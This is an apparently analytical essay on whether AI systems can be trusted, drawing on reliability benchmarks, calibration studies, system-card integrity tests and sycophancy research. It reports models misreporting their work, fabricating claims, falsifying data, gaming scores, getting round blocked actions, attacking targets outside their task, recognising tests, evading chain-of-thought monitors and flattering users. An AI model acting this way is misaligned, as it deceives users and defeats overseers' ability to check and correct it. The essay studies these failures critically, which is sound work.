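Computational reliabilism draws on three kinds of evidence: the system's technical performance, its grounding in scientific knowledge and methods, and the scrutiny its outputs receive from other researchers. For example, an AI system from BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system advised caution for those patients. The debate made the result more trustworthy without anyone having to examine the system's internal workings.

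Different kinds of evidence can support or correct one another, and people with relevant expertise help judge them. But a system can be reliable overall and still tell a patient with cancer that he is healthy. It is unclear whether his doctors may keep relying on it or must first reconsider the conditions in which they use it. Durán and Pozzi also warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few available indicators have too much influence on the verdict.

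Under one definition, an algorithm is reliable if it consistently gives scientifically valuable outputs "more often than not". This threshold is far too low for questions about drug interactions, where people need a standard that depends on how much harm an error could do. The evidence of reliability must also come from the task and the version of the system that people are using.

For most users, testing is still more practical than transparency, because a patient can use the results of competent tests without understanding neural networks. But transparency can show where those results might not apply. If an examiner found that a skin-cancer system was responding to the lighting in one clinic's photographs, its excellent record at that clinic would be little reason to use it elsewhere.

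### Can a reliable chatbot give knowledge?

Suppose good tests show that a chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time on questions like our patient's. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that she still could not come to know that her tablets are safe together merely by trusting its answer. He grants that generative AI is reliable in the sense that its answers are very probably correct. His argument is about how easily they could have been wrong:

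1. We should rely on something only if its success is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have failed.
2. Something can succeed almost every time without being safe.
3. Knowledge also requires safety. A person doesn't know something if the way she came to believe it could easily have given her a false belief.
4. Generative AI could easily give false answers, though it usually gives true ones.
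5. It is therefore an untrustworthy source of information, and trusting it is not by itself a way to gain knowledge.

To support the second premise, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens on 99 per cent of jumps but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. For the third, he imagines someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost. She is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know that it has lost. She would know if she read the result in a respected newspaper.

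The lottery example is the stronger of the two. A newspaper could be more likely to print the wrong numbers than a ticket is to win. If reading the newspaper still gives knowledge of the result, then knowledge must depend on something besides the probability of error. Not all philosophers accept that this other factor is safety, and Pritchard has debated Stephen Hetherington, who holds that knowledge can include luck.

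In the parachute example, a one per cent chance of death would put off most people, whether or not the parachute nearly fails on the other jumps. A fairer comparison is with a second parachute that also fails on one per cent of jumps but never comes close to failing on the rest. A skydiver seems to have no reason to prefer the second parachute, since the chance of death is the same. Safety may therefore be necessary for knowledge but not for sensible reliance. Our patient may care more about how likely and how harmful an error is than about whether she has knowledge in the philosopher's sense.

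The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Chatbots sometimes fabricate information, including sources that don't exist, and usually withdraw it as soon as the user objects. Pritchard thinks this shows indifference to the truth, because a liar would be more likely to defend the falsehood and a confused expert would have been trying to get it right. But indifference does not make a source unsafe, since we can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which is also indifferent to the truth.

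How easily errors occur is what matters, and this probably depends on the question. A chatbot might correctly name the capital of France however people phrase the question, yet invent a reference on an obscure point of law. Pritchard could reply that a person who believes both answers simply because the chatbot gave them would have believed a false one just as readily. This reply is good if the person trusts the chatbot about everything, but weaker if they trust it only on kinds of question where errors are extremely rare and have some way of knowing which those are.

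Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against independent evidence can gain knowledge with the chatbot's help, because her belief no longer rests on the answer alone. Pritchard therefore does not conclude that people should avoid chatbots.

### Task length and repeated runs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how their reliability changes with the difficulty of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI on each task six times, and fit a curve relating its success to human time. They then read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's time, and the AI usually finishes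 much faster.

The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's August 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent (tdo, 2025). The figures for the earlier model o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50 per cent horizon grew by about half and the 80 per cent horizon by a quarter.

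Even 80 per cent would be a poor standard for medical advice. A rough extrapolation from GPT-5's two figures, using METR's kind of curve, puts its 99 per cent horizon at tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Fithian (2026) gives another reason for caution in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A small change in a system's success rate could therefore move its 80 per cent horizon a long way within that range.

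Repeated runs show whether GPT-5 is more like the steady agent or the erratic one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for Pritchard's argument because it suggests that some successes are stable and others fragile. Knowing this would help a user only if she knew which kind of task she had.

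Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR can no longer measure them precisely. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. The range is this wide mainly because METR's test has too few tasks that the newest models can't do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

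Other measures suggest that reliability has improved more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found only small gains in overall reliability. The leading companies' models scored similarly. The results date from February 2026 and do not cover models released since.

### Real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Office work is usually less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 coding agents working for the company's own researchers completed, without help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

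These are large improvements in seven months, but the success rates are lower than METR's horizons might lead people to expect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people, and its researchers chose which ones to give the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have chosen different tasks as the agents improved. If they now give the agents harder work, the figures understate the agents' progress.

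The agents' success also depended on the kind of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring model training and 72 per cent at answering technical questions, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent's success at monitoring training is therefore little reason to trust it to write that code.

Tasks that require judgement seem especially hard. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried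 six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the group's standard for an employee, although the two models in the title led Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

### Confident mistakes

A system that made many mistakes could still be useful if it warned people when it was unsure. This requires good *calibration*, meaning answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. But calibration alone is not enough. A chatbot that is right 82 per cent of the time and always reports 82 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

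In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested leading models from six companies on 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents. A question might require the model to find the version of a fund's rules in force on a certain date, then a limit in those rules, then the fund's value. Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full collection. The table gives the share of answers marked correct.

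| Model | All questions, relevant documents only | All questions, full collection | Two look-ups, full collection | Five look-ups, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 82.9% | 78.9% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.4% | 77.9% | 100% | 71.4% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89.4% | 80.5% | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0% | 74.0% | 95.8% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 67.5% | 91.7% | 38.1% |
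| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82.9% | 74.0% | 100% | 47.6% |

Accuracy falls faster as the number of look-ups grows than it would if each look-up had the same, independent chance of error. Gemini scored 91.7 per cent on questions with two look-ups, which implies about 96 per cent per look-up. At that rate it would score 81 per cent on questions with five, but it scored 38 per cent. The five-look-up figures come from only seven questions, and Sánchez did not prove that each question needed all its look-ups, but the decline appears in every model.

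The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 83 per cent of the answers were correct. Fable 5's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. In the same condition, it stated a confidence of 90 or more for 97 answers, with an average of 94.5, and about 95 per cent of these were correct.

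A user who double-checked every Fable 5 answer with a confidence below 90 would have checked 26 answers and caught 8 of its 13 errors. The same rule would have caught none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 errors. Fable 5 became somewhat overconfident when it had to search the full collection. The answers it gave there had an average confidence of 93.5, and 89 per cent of them were right.

Across the six models, 72 per cent of wrong answers in the full collection came with a confidence of 80 or more. This figure is probably too high, because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers over details such as the format of a date. A provisional re-marking lowered it to about 50 per cent. Sánchez, who works for a company called Toryx, reviewed the marking himself, though without knowing which model had given which answer. No model declined to answer, but the test did not offer that option.

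Fabrication can be harder to notice than an ordinary error. While Sánchez was preparing the paper in September 2026 with Fable 5's help, the model gave him accurate tables from his results and three unfounded claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. He became suspicious because he knew the study's design. After checking his files, he challenged the model, and it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." One case doesn't show how often this happens. But a reader who checked a few numbers in the tables would have found them correct, and might then have believed the rest.

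Asking a second chatbot only partly solves the problem. The six models tended to get the same questions wrong, though how strongly depended on the marking. Among questions that at least one model got wrong, the share that most models got wrong was 47 per cent under the original marking and 14 per cent under the provisional marking. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

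### When reliance is reasonable

The case for relying on current systems is strongest for short, well-defined tasks on which people have tested the same version many times. Tasks that involve finding a fact by looking up two things in a set of documents nearly fit this description, at least where an occasional error would do little harm. Many routine questions about common medicines also nearly fit, judging by the averages for Copilot and Gemini. The evidence does not support leaving a system unsupervised on long chains of research, or on work that has to be judged subjectively, if a mistake would have serious consequences.

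Users are better able to catch errors when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A programmer can run the code, and an analyst can open the document cited for a figure. Even then, the check may cover only part of what matters. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people assessed their work as a whole than when a computer scored it.

Our patient has few such advantages, and a wrong answer may sound to her exactly like a right one. If she knew that the chatbot was 99 per cent accurate on common drugs and 59 per cent on rare combinations, she could at least decide when to ring a pharmacist. The chatbot's answer won't include those figures, so someone has to test the common and rare cases separately and publish both results.

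## Integrity: whether a system does what it says

Suppose someone publishes those results, and the patient's chatbot does well on rare combinations. She asks about her tablets, and it replies that it has looked them up in a current interaction table and found no problem. But its search tool wasn't working, so it answered from its training alone. The answer may still be right, but its claim to have checked the table is false and may be why she doesn't ring a pharmacist.

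The chatbot here lacks integrity, which is separate from reliability. A person has integrity if she keeps to acceptable principles, so that her conduct matches what she professes whether or not anyone is watching. A pharmacist who tells customers that she double-checks every prescription shows integrity by doing it on a busy Saturday as well as during an inspection, and by admitting it on the day she forgets. Because the principles must be acceptable, Mayer and colleagues' example of a manager devoted to profit at all costs lacks integrity.

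It is unclear whether a machine can hold principles, but researchers can test whether a system reports its own work truthfully, acts on the principles that it or its developer says it has, and behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A system that failed any of these tests would lack something people expect from a person of integrity.

### The system and its developer

Evidence about a company's integrity is weak evidence about the integrity of its system, and vice versa. A company can honestly publish that its model lies, and a dishonest company could sell a model that is consistent in steering patients towards a sponsor's tablets. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that designers are implicated in violating norms of honesty if their choices encourage people to over-rely on a system and so lead to deception.

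OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows why the two need separate treatment. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the company's "most aligned", meaning roughly that it does what its developers and users intend. On the same day OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, which includes failures that outside evaluators found. Six days later OpenAI expanded the limitations in the card, adding that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model will behave reliably in other settings. This candour counts in OpenAI's favour, but most of the figures below come from the card, so anyone who uses them is trusting the company to have reported them accurately.

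### Lying and being wrong

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so a test of honesty has to establish what a model "believes" as well as what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does both. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers first elicit the model's belief, then pressure the model to say something else. If the two statements conflict, the model counts as dishonest, whether or not what it said under pressure is true.

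Suppose a chatbot says that verapamil and Paxlovid interact when someone asks it plainly. A pharmacy then instructs it to reassure customers so that they complete their orders, and it tells our patient that the combination is safe. By this standard it has lied. A chatbot that gave the same reassurance because it was wrong about the pharmacology would have been honest but inaccurate. A chatbot with a false belief could even lie under pressure and happen to say something true.

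The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples and six kinds of pressure. In one kind, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In another, researchers test whether it will stand by a false statement it made earlier. In a third, they give it facts in private and encourage it to tell the user a different story. They don't need to ask what the model believes in this third case, because the facts are in its instructions.

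Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models of the time scored well on existing tests of truthfulness but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. The researchers argue that many of those tests measured accuracy instead. The results date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current models lie, but they show that a developer can make a model more knowledgeable without making it more honest.

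In these tests, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it towards another. This is a reasonable working definition, although a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. Who asked for the falsehood also matters. A model that writes disinformation on request has not deceived the person who requested it. In the pharmacy example, the chatbot deceives the patient, but the pharmacy wrote the instruction and deserves most of the blame.

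### Reports of its own work

An AI system can misreport what it has done even when no business has told it to lie. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports, such as claiming to have run a check that they hadn't run. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable, as in our patient's case. Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses to discourage deception in its own products, so neither result describes ordinary use.

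Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in the same card, gave the models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Astra falsified nothing in those runs, compared with about 34 cases expected at its earlier rate, so the explanation seems to have made a difference. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them. This is worrying even at a low rate, because asking is the obvious way for a user to discover a false report.

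A system can also misrepresent its work without writing anything false, by exploiting a gap in the scoring so that an unfinished task counts as finished. The security company Gray Swan tested models for this in 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, did it 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates differ so much that a good result for one company's model is no reason to trust another's.

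### Stated principles and conduct

Any chatbot can list good principles, so checking its integrity means testing what it does. OpenAI trains its models on the Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave, and its card includes several tests of whether they respect limits. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something it should not have. The first three rows are for the highest reasoning setting.

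| Conduct in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or got round an action that a safety check had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in office work, without a written policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in office work, with a written policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

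The written policy in the last row tells the model when it must stop and get the user's approval. It more than halved Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions but hardly changed Astra's, which was already low. Even with the policy, Astra's rate was 4.3 per cent. OpenAI made these office tasks deliberately confusing, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer mistakes.

The planted-target test followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In its launch post, OpenAI cited Astra's result of 0 per cent as evidence that people could delegate tasks to the model more confidently. But the test covered only two planted services, and a different test gave a less reassuring result.

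The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In some of these, it invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. Other AI models simulated all of this, so no real project was harmed.

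The institute then read Astra's written reasoning in a group of runs that were especially likely to lead it to exceed the task's limits. Astra discussed those limits in every run and often broke them anyway. It frequently tried to ask the user's permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when it had noted in its reasoning that they were automated. Because Astra had stated the limits itself, breaking them is close to what people mean by a gap between professed values and conduct.

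When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number of attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. Much of the problem may therefore be that the model treats anything nobody has forbidden as permitted. OpenAI gives the same explanation for most misconduct in its models' coding work. But people expect a person of integrity to respect some limits without being told, as when a plumber who has been lent a house key leaves the owner's letters unread.

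### Recognising a test

These results are useful only if models behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. Developers therefore check whether a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, which is a sign of *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7 per cent. Because of Astra's rates, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

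Suppose a system misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises half its tests, each test has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, and it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing 50 independent tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 50. A clean record would then be almost no evidence of good behaviour, because a well-behaved system and this one would both probably have one.

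If models recognised tests at the rates Apollo reported, a large and varied set of tests would still have some value. But Apollo used six scenarios, and running the same scenario thousands of times does not provide thousands of independent tests. The most serious temptations may also be the easiest to recognise as artificial. Researchers also do not know how often a model detects a test without mentioning it. The same doubt applies to tests of lying, respecting limits and gaming a score, since a model that recognised those tests could pass them and still behave badly elsewhere.

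Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly concludes that a software project is imaginary may attack it because no one can be harmed. The AI Security Institute says that its results would be notably weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only for this reason, and it is running further experiments to find out whether it did. The Institute adds that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then went beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that believes it is in a test might therefore still do real damage.

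OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept the earlier conversation in each and had each model produce a new final turn, while another AI simulated the tools. A monitoring program flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra had been asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret access token and used it to read messages without asking permission.

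These tasks looked much more like ordinary use. When a judging model compared an original run with its simulated counterpart, it mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where a perfect imitation would score about 50. Astra's reasoning still mentioned testing in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that the improvement is real, at least for programming inside OpenAI, but it does not show how Astra behaves with patients.

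### What written reasoning reveals

Evaluators detect evaluation awareness mainly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text can influence the answer because the model's later words depend on it. On a difficult problem, the model may need to write out intermediate steps, and a reader can then see much of how it reached the answer.

A model's chain of thought is not a full record of what produced its answer. The model may need no written steps for an easy question, and it can leave out something that affected the result. Suppose a chatbot's instructions mention a sponsor, and it recommends the sponsor's painkiller. Its reasoning might discuss only price and side effects, even if it would have recommended a different painkiller without that mention. Testers could not detect this from the reasoning alone, but they can find out by removing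 the mention of the sponsor and asking the question again.

In September 2026 this evidence became weaker for OpenAI's leading model, Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less *monitorable* than Sol, meaning that monitors were less likely to detect misconduct. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Testers found that it could do badly on purpose without being caught when told to, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

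Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, which leaves monitors with only its actions. OpenAI thinks monitors could catch many highly destructive acts from actions alone. But a model that deliberately did poor research could look just like one that was bad at research. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately less of it. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training.

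Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do but are weak evidence that it tries to do so in ordinary use. OpenAI released the model because its tests of conduct showed that Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol. But the monitor that counted serious misconduct in the 54,218 tasks judged the models' chains of thought, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less that was incriminating. This probably can't explain the whole difference, since deleting someone's data is visible however little a model writes about it.

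One critic argues in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign. The critic also thinks OpenAI was not justified in claiming that Astra cannot hide its real reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI's evidence is that it looked for such reasoning and found none, which would be more convincing if the model were easier to monitor.

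### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version did worse on two of the tests of integrity. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or reporting its work to users.

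Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and having it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use, but training it never to give up may lead it to treat those limits as obstacles too. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use training that rewards the right behaviour.

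Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception". In a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

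IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI designed the new model for projects such as drafting an investment memo. If the model couldn't open one of the accounts of the company it was writing about and didn't say so, the memo could mislead readers about how complete it was, even if every sentence in it were true.

OpenAI made a sacrifice by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and that is better evidence of its integrity than a statement of principles would be. But the company then released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles, and Jain's published remarks give no threshold for judging whether that model met the standard GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That seems right if the new model recognises more of its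 tests, since the same score is then weaker evidence of good conduct. He also claims that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but the results do not show this.

### Consistency without commitment

A philosopher who accepts Hawley's view that trust depends on commitments might object to calling any of this integrity, because a system without commitments cannot keep or break them. Such a system can be consistent, as a good clock is, but a person of integrity keeps to her principles because they are hers, sometimes to her own disadvantage. On this view, even passing every test honestly would show only that a model is consistent.

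Our patient could reply that she only needs the chatbot to tell her when its search tool has failed, even if a pharmacy would prefer her to feel reassured, and whether or not anyone is testing it. If it does so under all these conditions, it is hard to see what a commitment to principles would add for her.

A user who cares only about a system's conduct still has reason to care what causes it. No one can test every condition, and why a system behaves well affects what it will do in the untested ones. An employer who behaves well only for fear of a lawsuit might do so consistently until the law changes. Similarly, training that rewards a model for reports that look honest to its testers could produce a model that is truthful only where they can check.

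A stable disposition to report failures could be that cause. It would serve the patient as well as a moral commitment would, provided it also worked when nobody was checking. But it would not give her anyone to hold to account if the chatbot reported a search it never ran. She would have to turn to the company, and she would need to know what it had promised.

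## Good intentions: whether a system, or its maker, acts for the user's good

Suppose a company kept its promises that its chatbot would know pharmacology and admit when a search had failed. A patient tells the chatbot that she stopped taking verapamil, her blood-pressure medication, last week because it made her tired, and asks whether that was the right decision. It replies that she listened to her body and did what was right for her. The reply misstates no facts about verapamil, but someone who cared about her would have told her to ring her doctor.

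*Towards the Ultimate Programming Language* (Sawicki, Śmiałek and Skowron, 2024) uses Aristotle's idea that a benevolent person understands what is good for someone else and works to bring it about. This takes more than good manners, and a benevolent person may not act friendly at all.

People who ask whether an AI means well may be asking whether it has intentions, whether its behaviour serves the user, or whether its makers meant it to. The answers can differ. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but it protects the household, as its makers intended. A slot machine also has no intentions, and its makers designed it to work at the player's expense. A chatbot might have the goal of helping someone and still harm her because it was wrong about what would help.

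### Does a chatbot want anything?

To have good intentions towards the patient, a chatbot itself would need some idea of what is good for her and a goal of bringing it about that affects its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or goals at all. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a cautious form of *inflationism*, the view that at least some descriptions of models as having beliefs or goals are correct. *Deflationists* reject all such descriptions. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, which makes language models.

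Grzankowski and colleagues start from how we would treat a pen pal. After years of letters that showed a coherent outlook and an interest in the conversation, you would conclude that the writer had a mind, even if you had never met. They think similar evidence from a chatbot should count in the same way until someone gives a good reason to discount it.

Deflationists often point out that models fail when a task changes slightly. This gives grounds to suspect memorisation, just as a tutor would suspect it if his student did well on his own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. For example, in an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is her son. Some models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother even when the riddle said that his mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues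 reply that people make similar mistakes. Many people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, without noticing that it was Noah's ark, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason.

Deflationists also argue that a model only predicts the next word, because that is what developers trained it to do. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that, even if true, this does not rule out a goal, just as an account of someone's neurons does not rule out that she reached for the glass because she was thirsty. The explanation also fits anything a model might write, so it is little help in predicting what a particular model will do. They accept that the argument is stronger against models' reports of feelings. Models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe their experiences, which could fully explain why models produce such descriptions.

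They therefore separate undemanding mental states from demanding ones. On an account like the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and has the right kind of influence on behaviour, and a language model might have such states. Consciousness and moral agency probably require much more. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes a similar view of language agents, systems built around a language model that store their plans and goals as text. It concludes that a wide range of theories imply such agents can have beliefs and desires, though a theory that ties beliefs to humanlike inner workings might not.

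*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have real intentionality or agency. It discusses an argument that a model's words can be about the world because its internal states correspond to things in the world. On that argument, "verapamil interacts with Paxlovid" is about two drugs even when a chatbot writes it. But this does not show that the chatbot means anything by it. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature even though the thermometer does not intend to inform anyone.

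The two sides accept different evidence. Inflationists give weight to coherent, goal-directed behaviour, especially if assuming a goal helps people predict what the system will do. Deflationists want to see abilities that persist when the wording and setting change. Some also require a particular history, such as having learned language by sharing thoughts with other speakers. Neither side should give much weight to a chatbot's statements about itself, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats as weak evidence.

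A chatbot could have goals without being benevolent. If it wanted the user's approval, for example, it would congratulate a patient on stopping her tablets. If it had a stable goal of protecting her health, it would pursue that goal even when she was clearly hoping for a different answer. Researchers can test for this behaviour without first settling whether a goal causes it.

### How training can teach flattery

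*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Early studies measured whether models agreed with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a broader kind, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can flatter a user in this way even while contradicting her. If she says she thinks she did something wrong, for example, it might reply that she did what was right for her.

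Developers can produce a flattering model without meaning to. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The ratings alone do not show whether people liked an answer because it was correct or because it agreed with them.

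Training a model on human ratings can turn raters' slight preference into the model's strong habit. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 55 per cent of the time. The flattering answer then has a slightly higher predicted rating in every such case. A model trained hard enough to maximise that rating would learn to flatter nearly every time, not 55 per cent of the time. Developers can work against this, for instance by telling raters to mark flattery down.

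Cheng and colleagues argue that training on user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards flattery. They measured how often models flatter people and whether people prefer it, and the results fit this explanation, but they did not test it by training a model.

Researchers tested 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on general requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, and statements about harmful or dishonest acts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the Reddit conflicts, although the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of them. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful or dishonest acts, which included copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

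These figures have limitations. The researchers chose Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of approval was zero by design, and a forum's verdict can be wrong. For the other two collections, they counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, typically less than a third of the total. A model that usually gave neutral advice could therefore score high because of a few replies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

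### What flattery does to people

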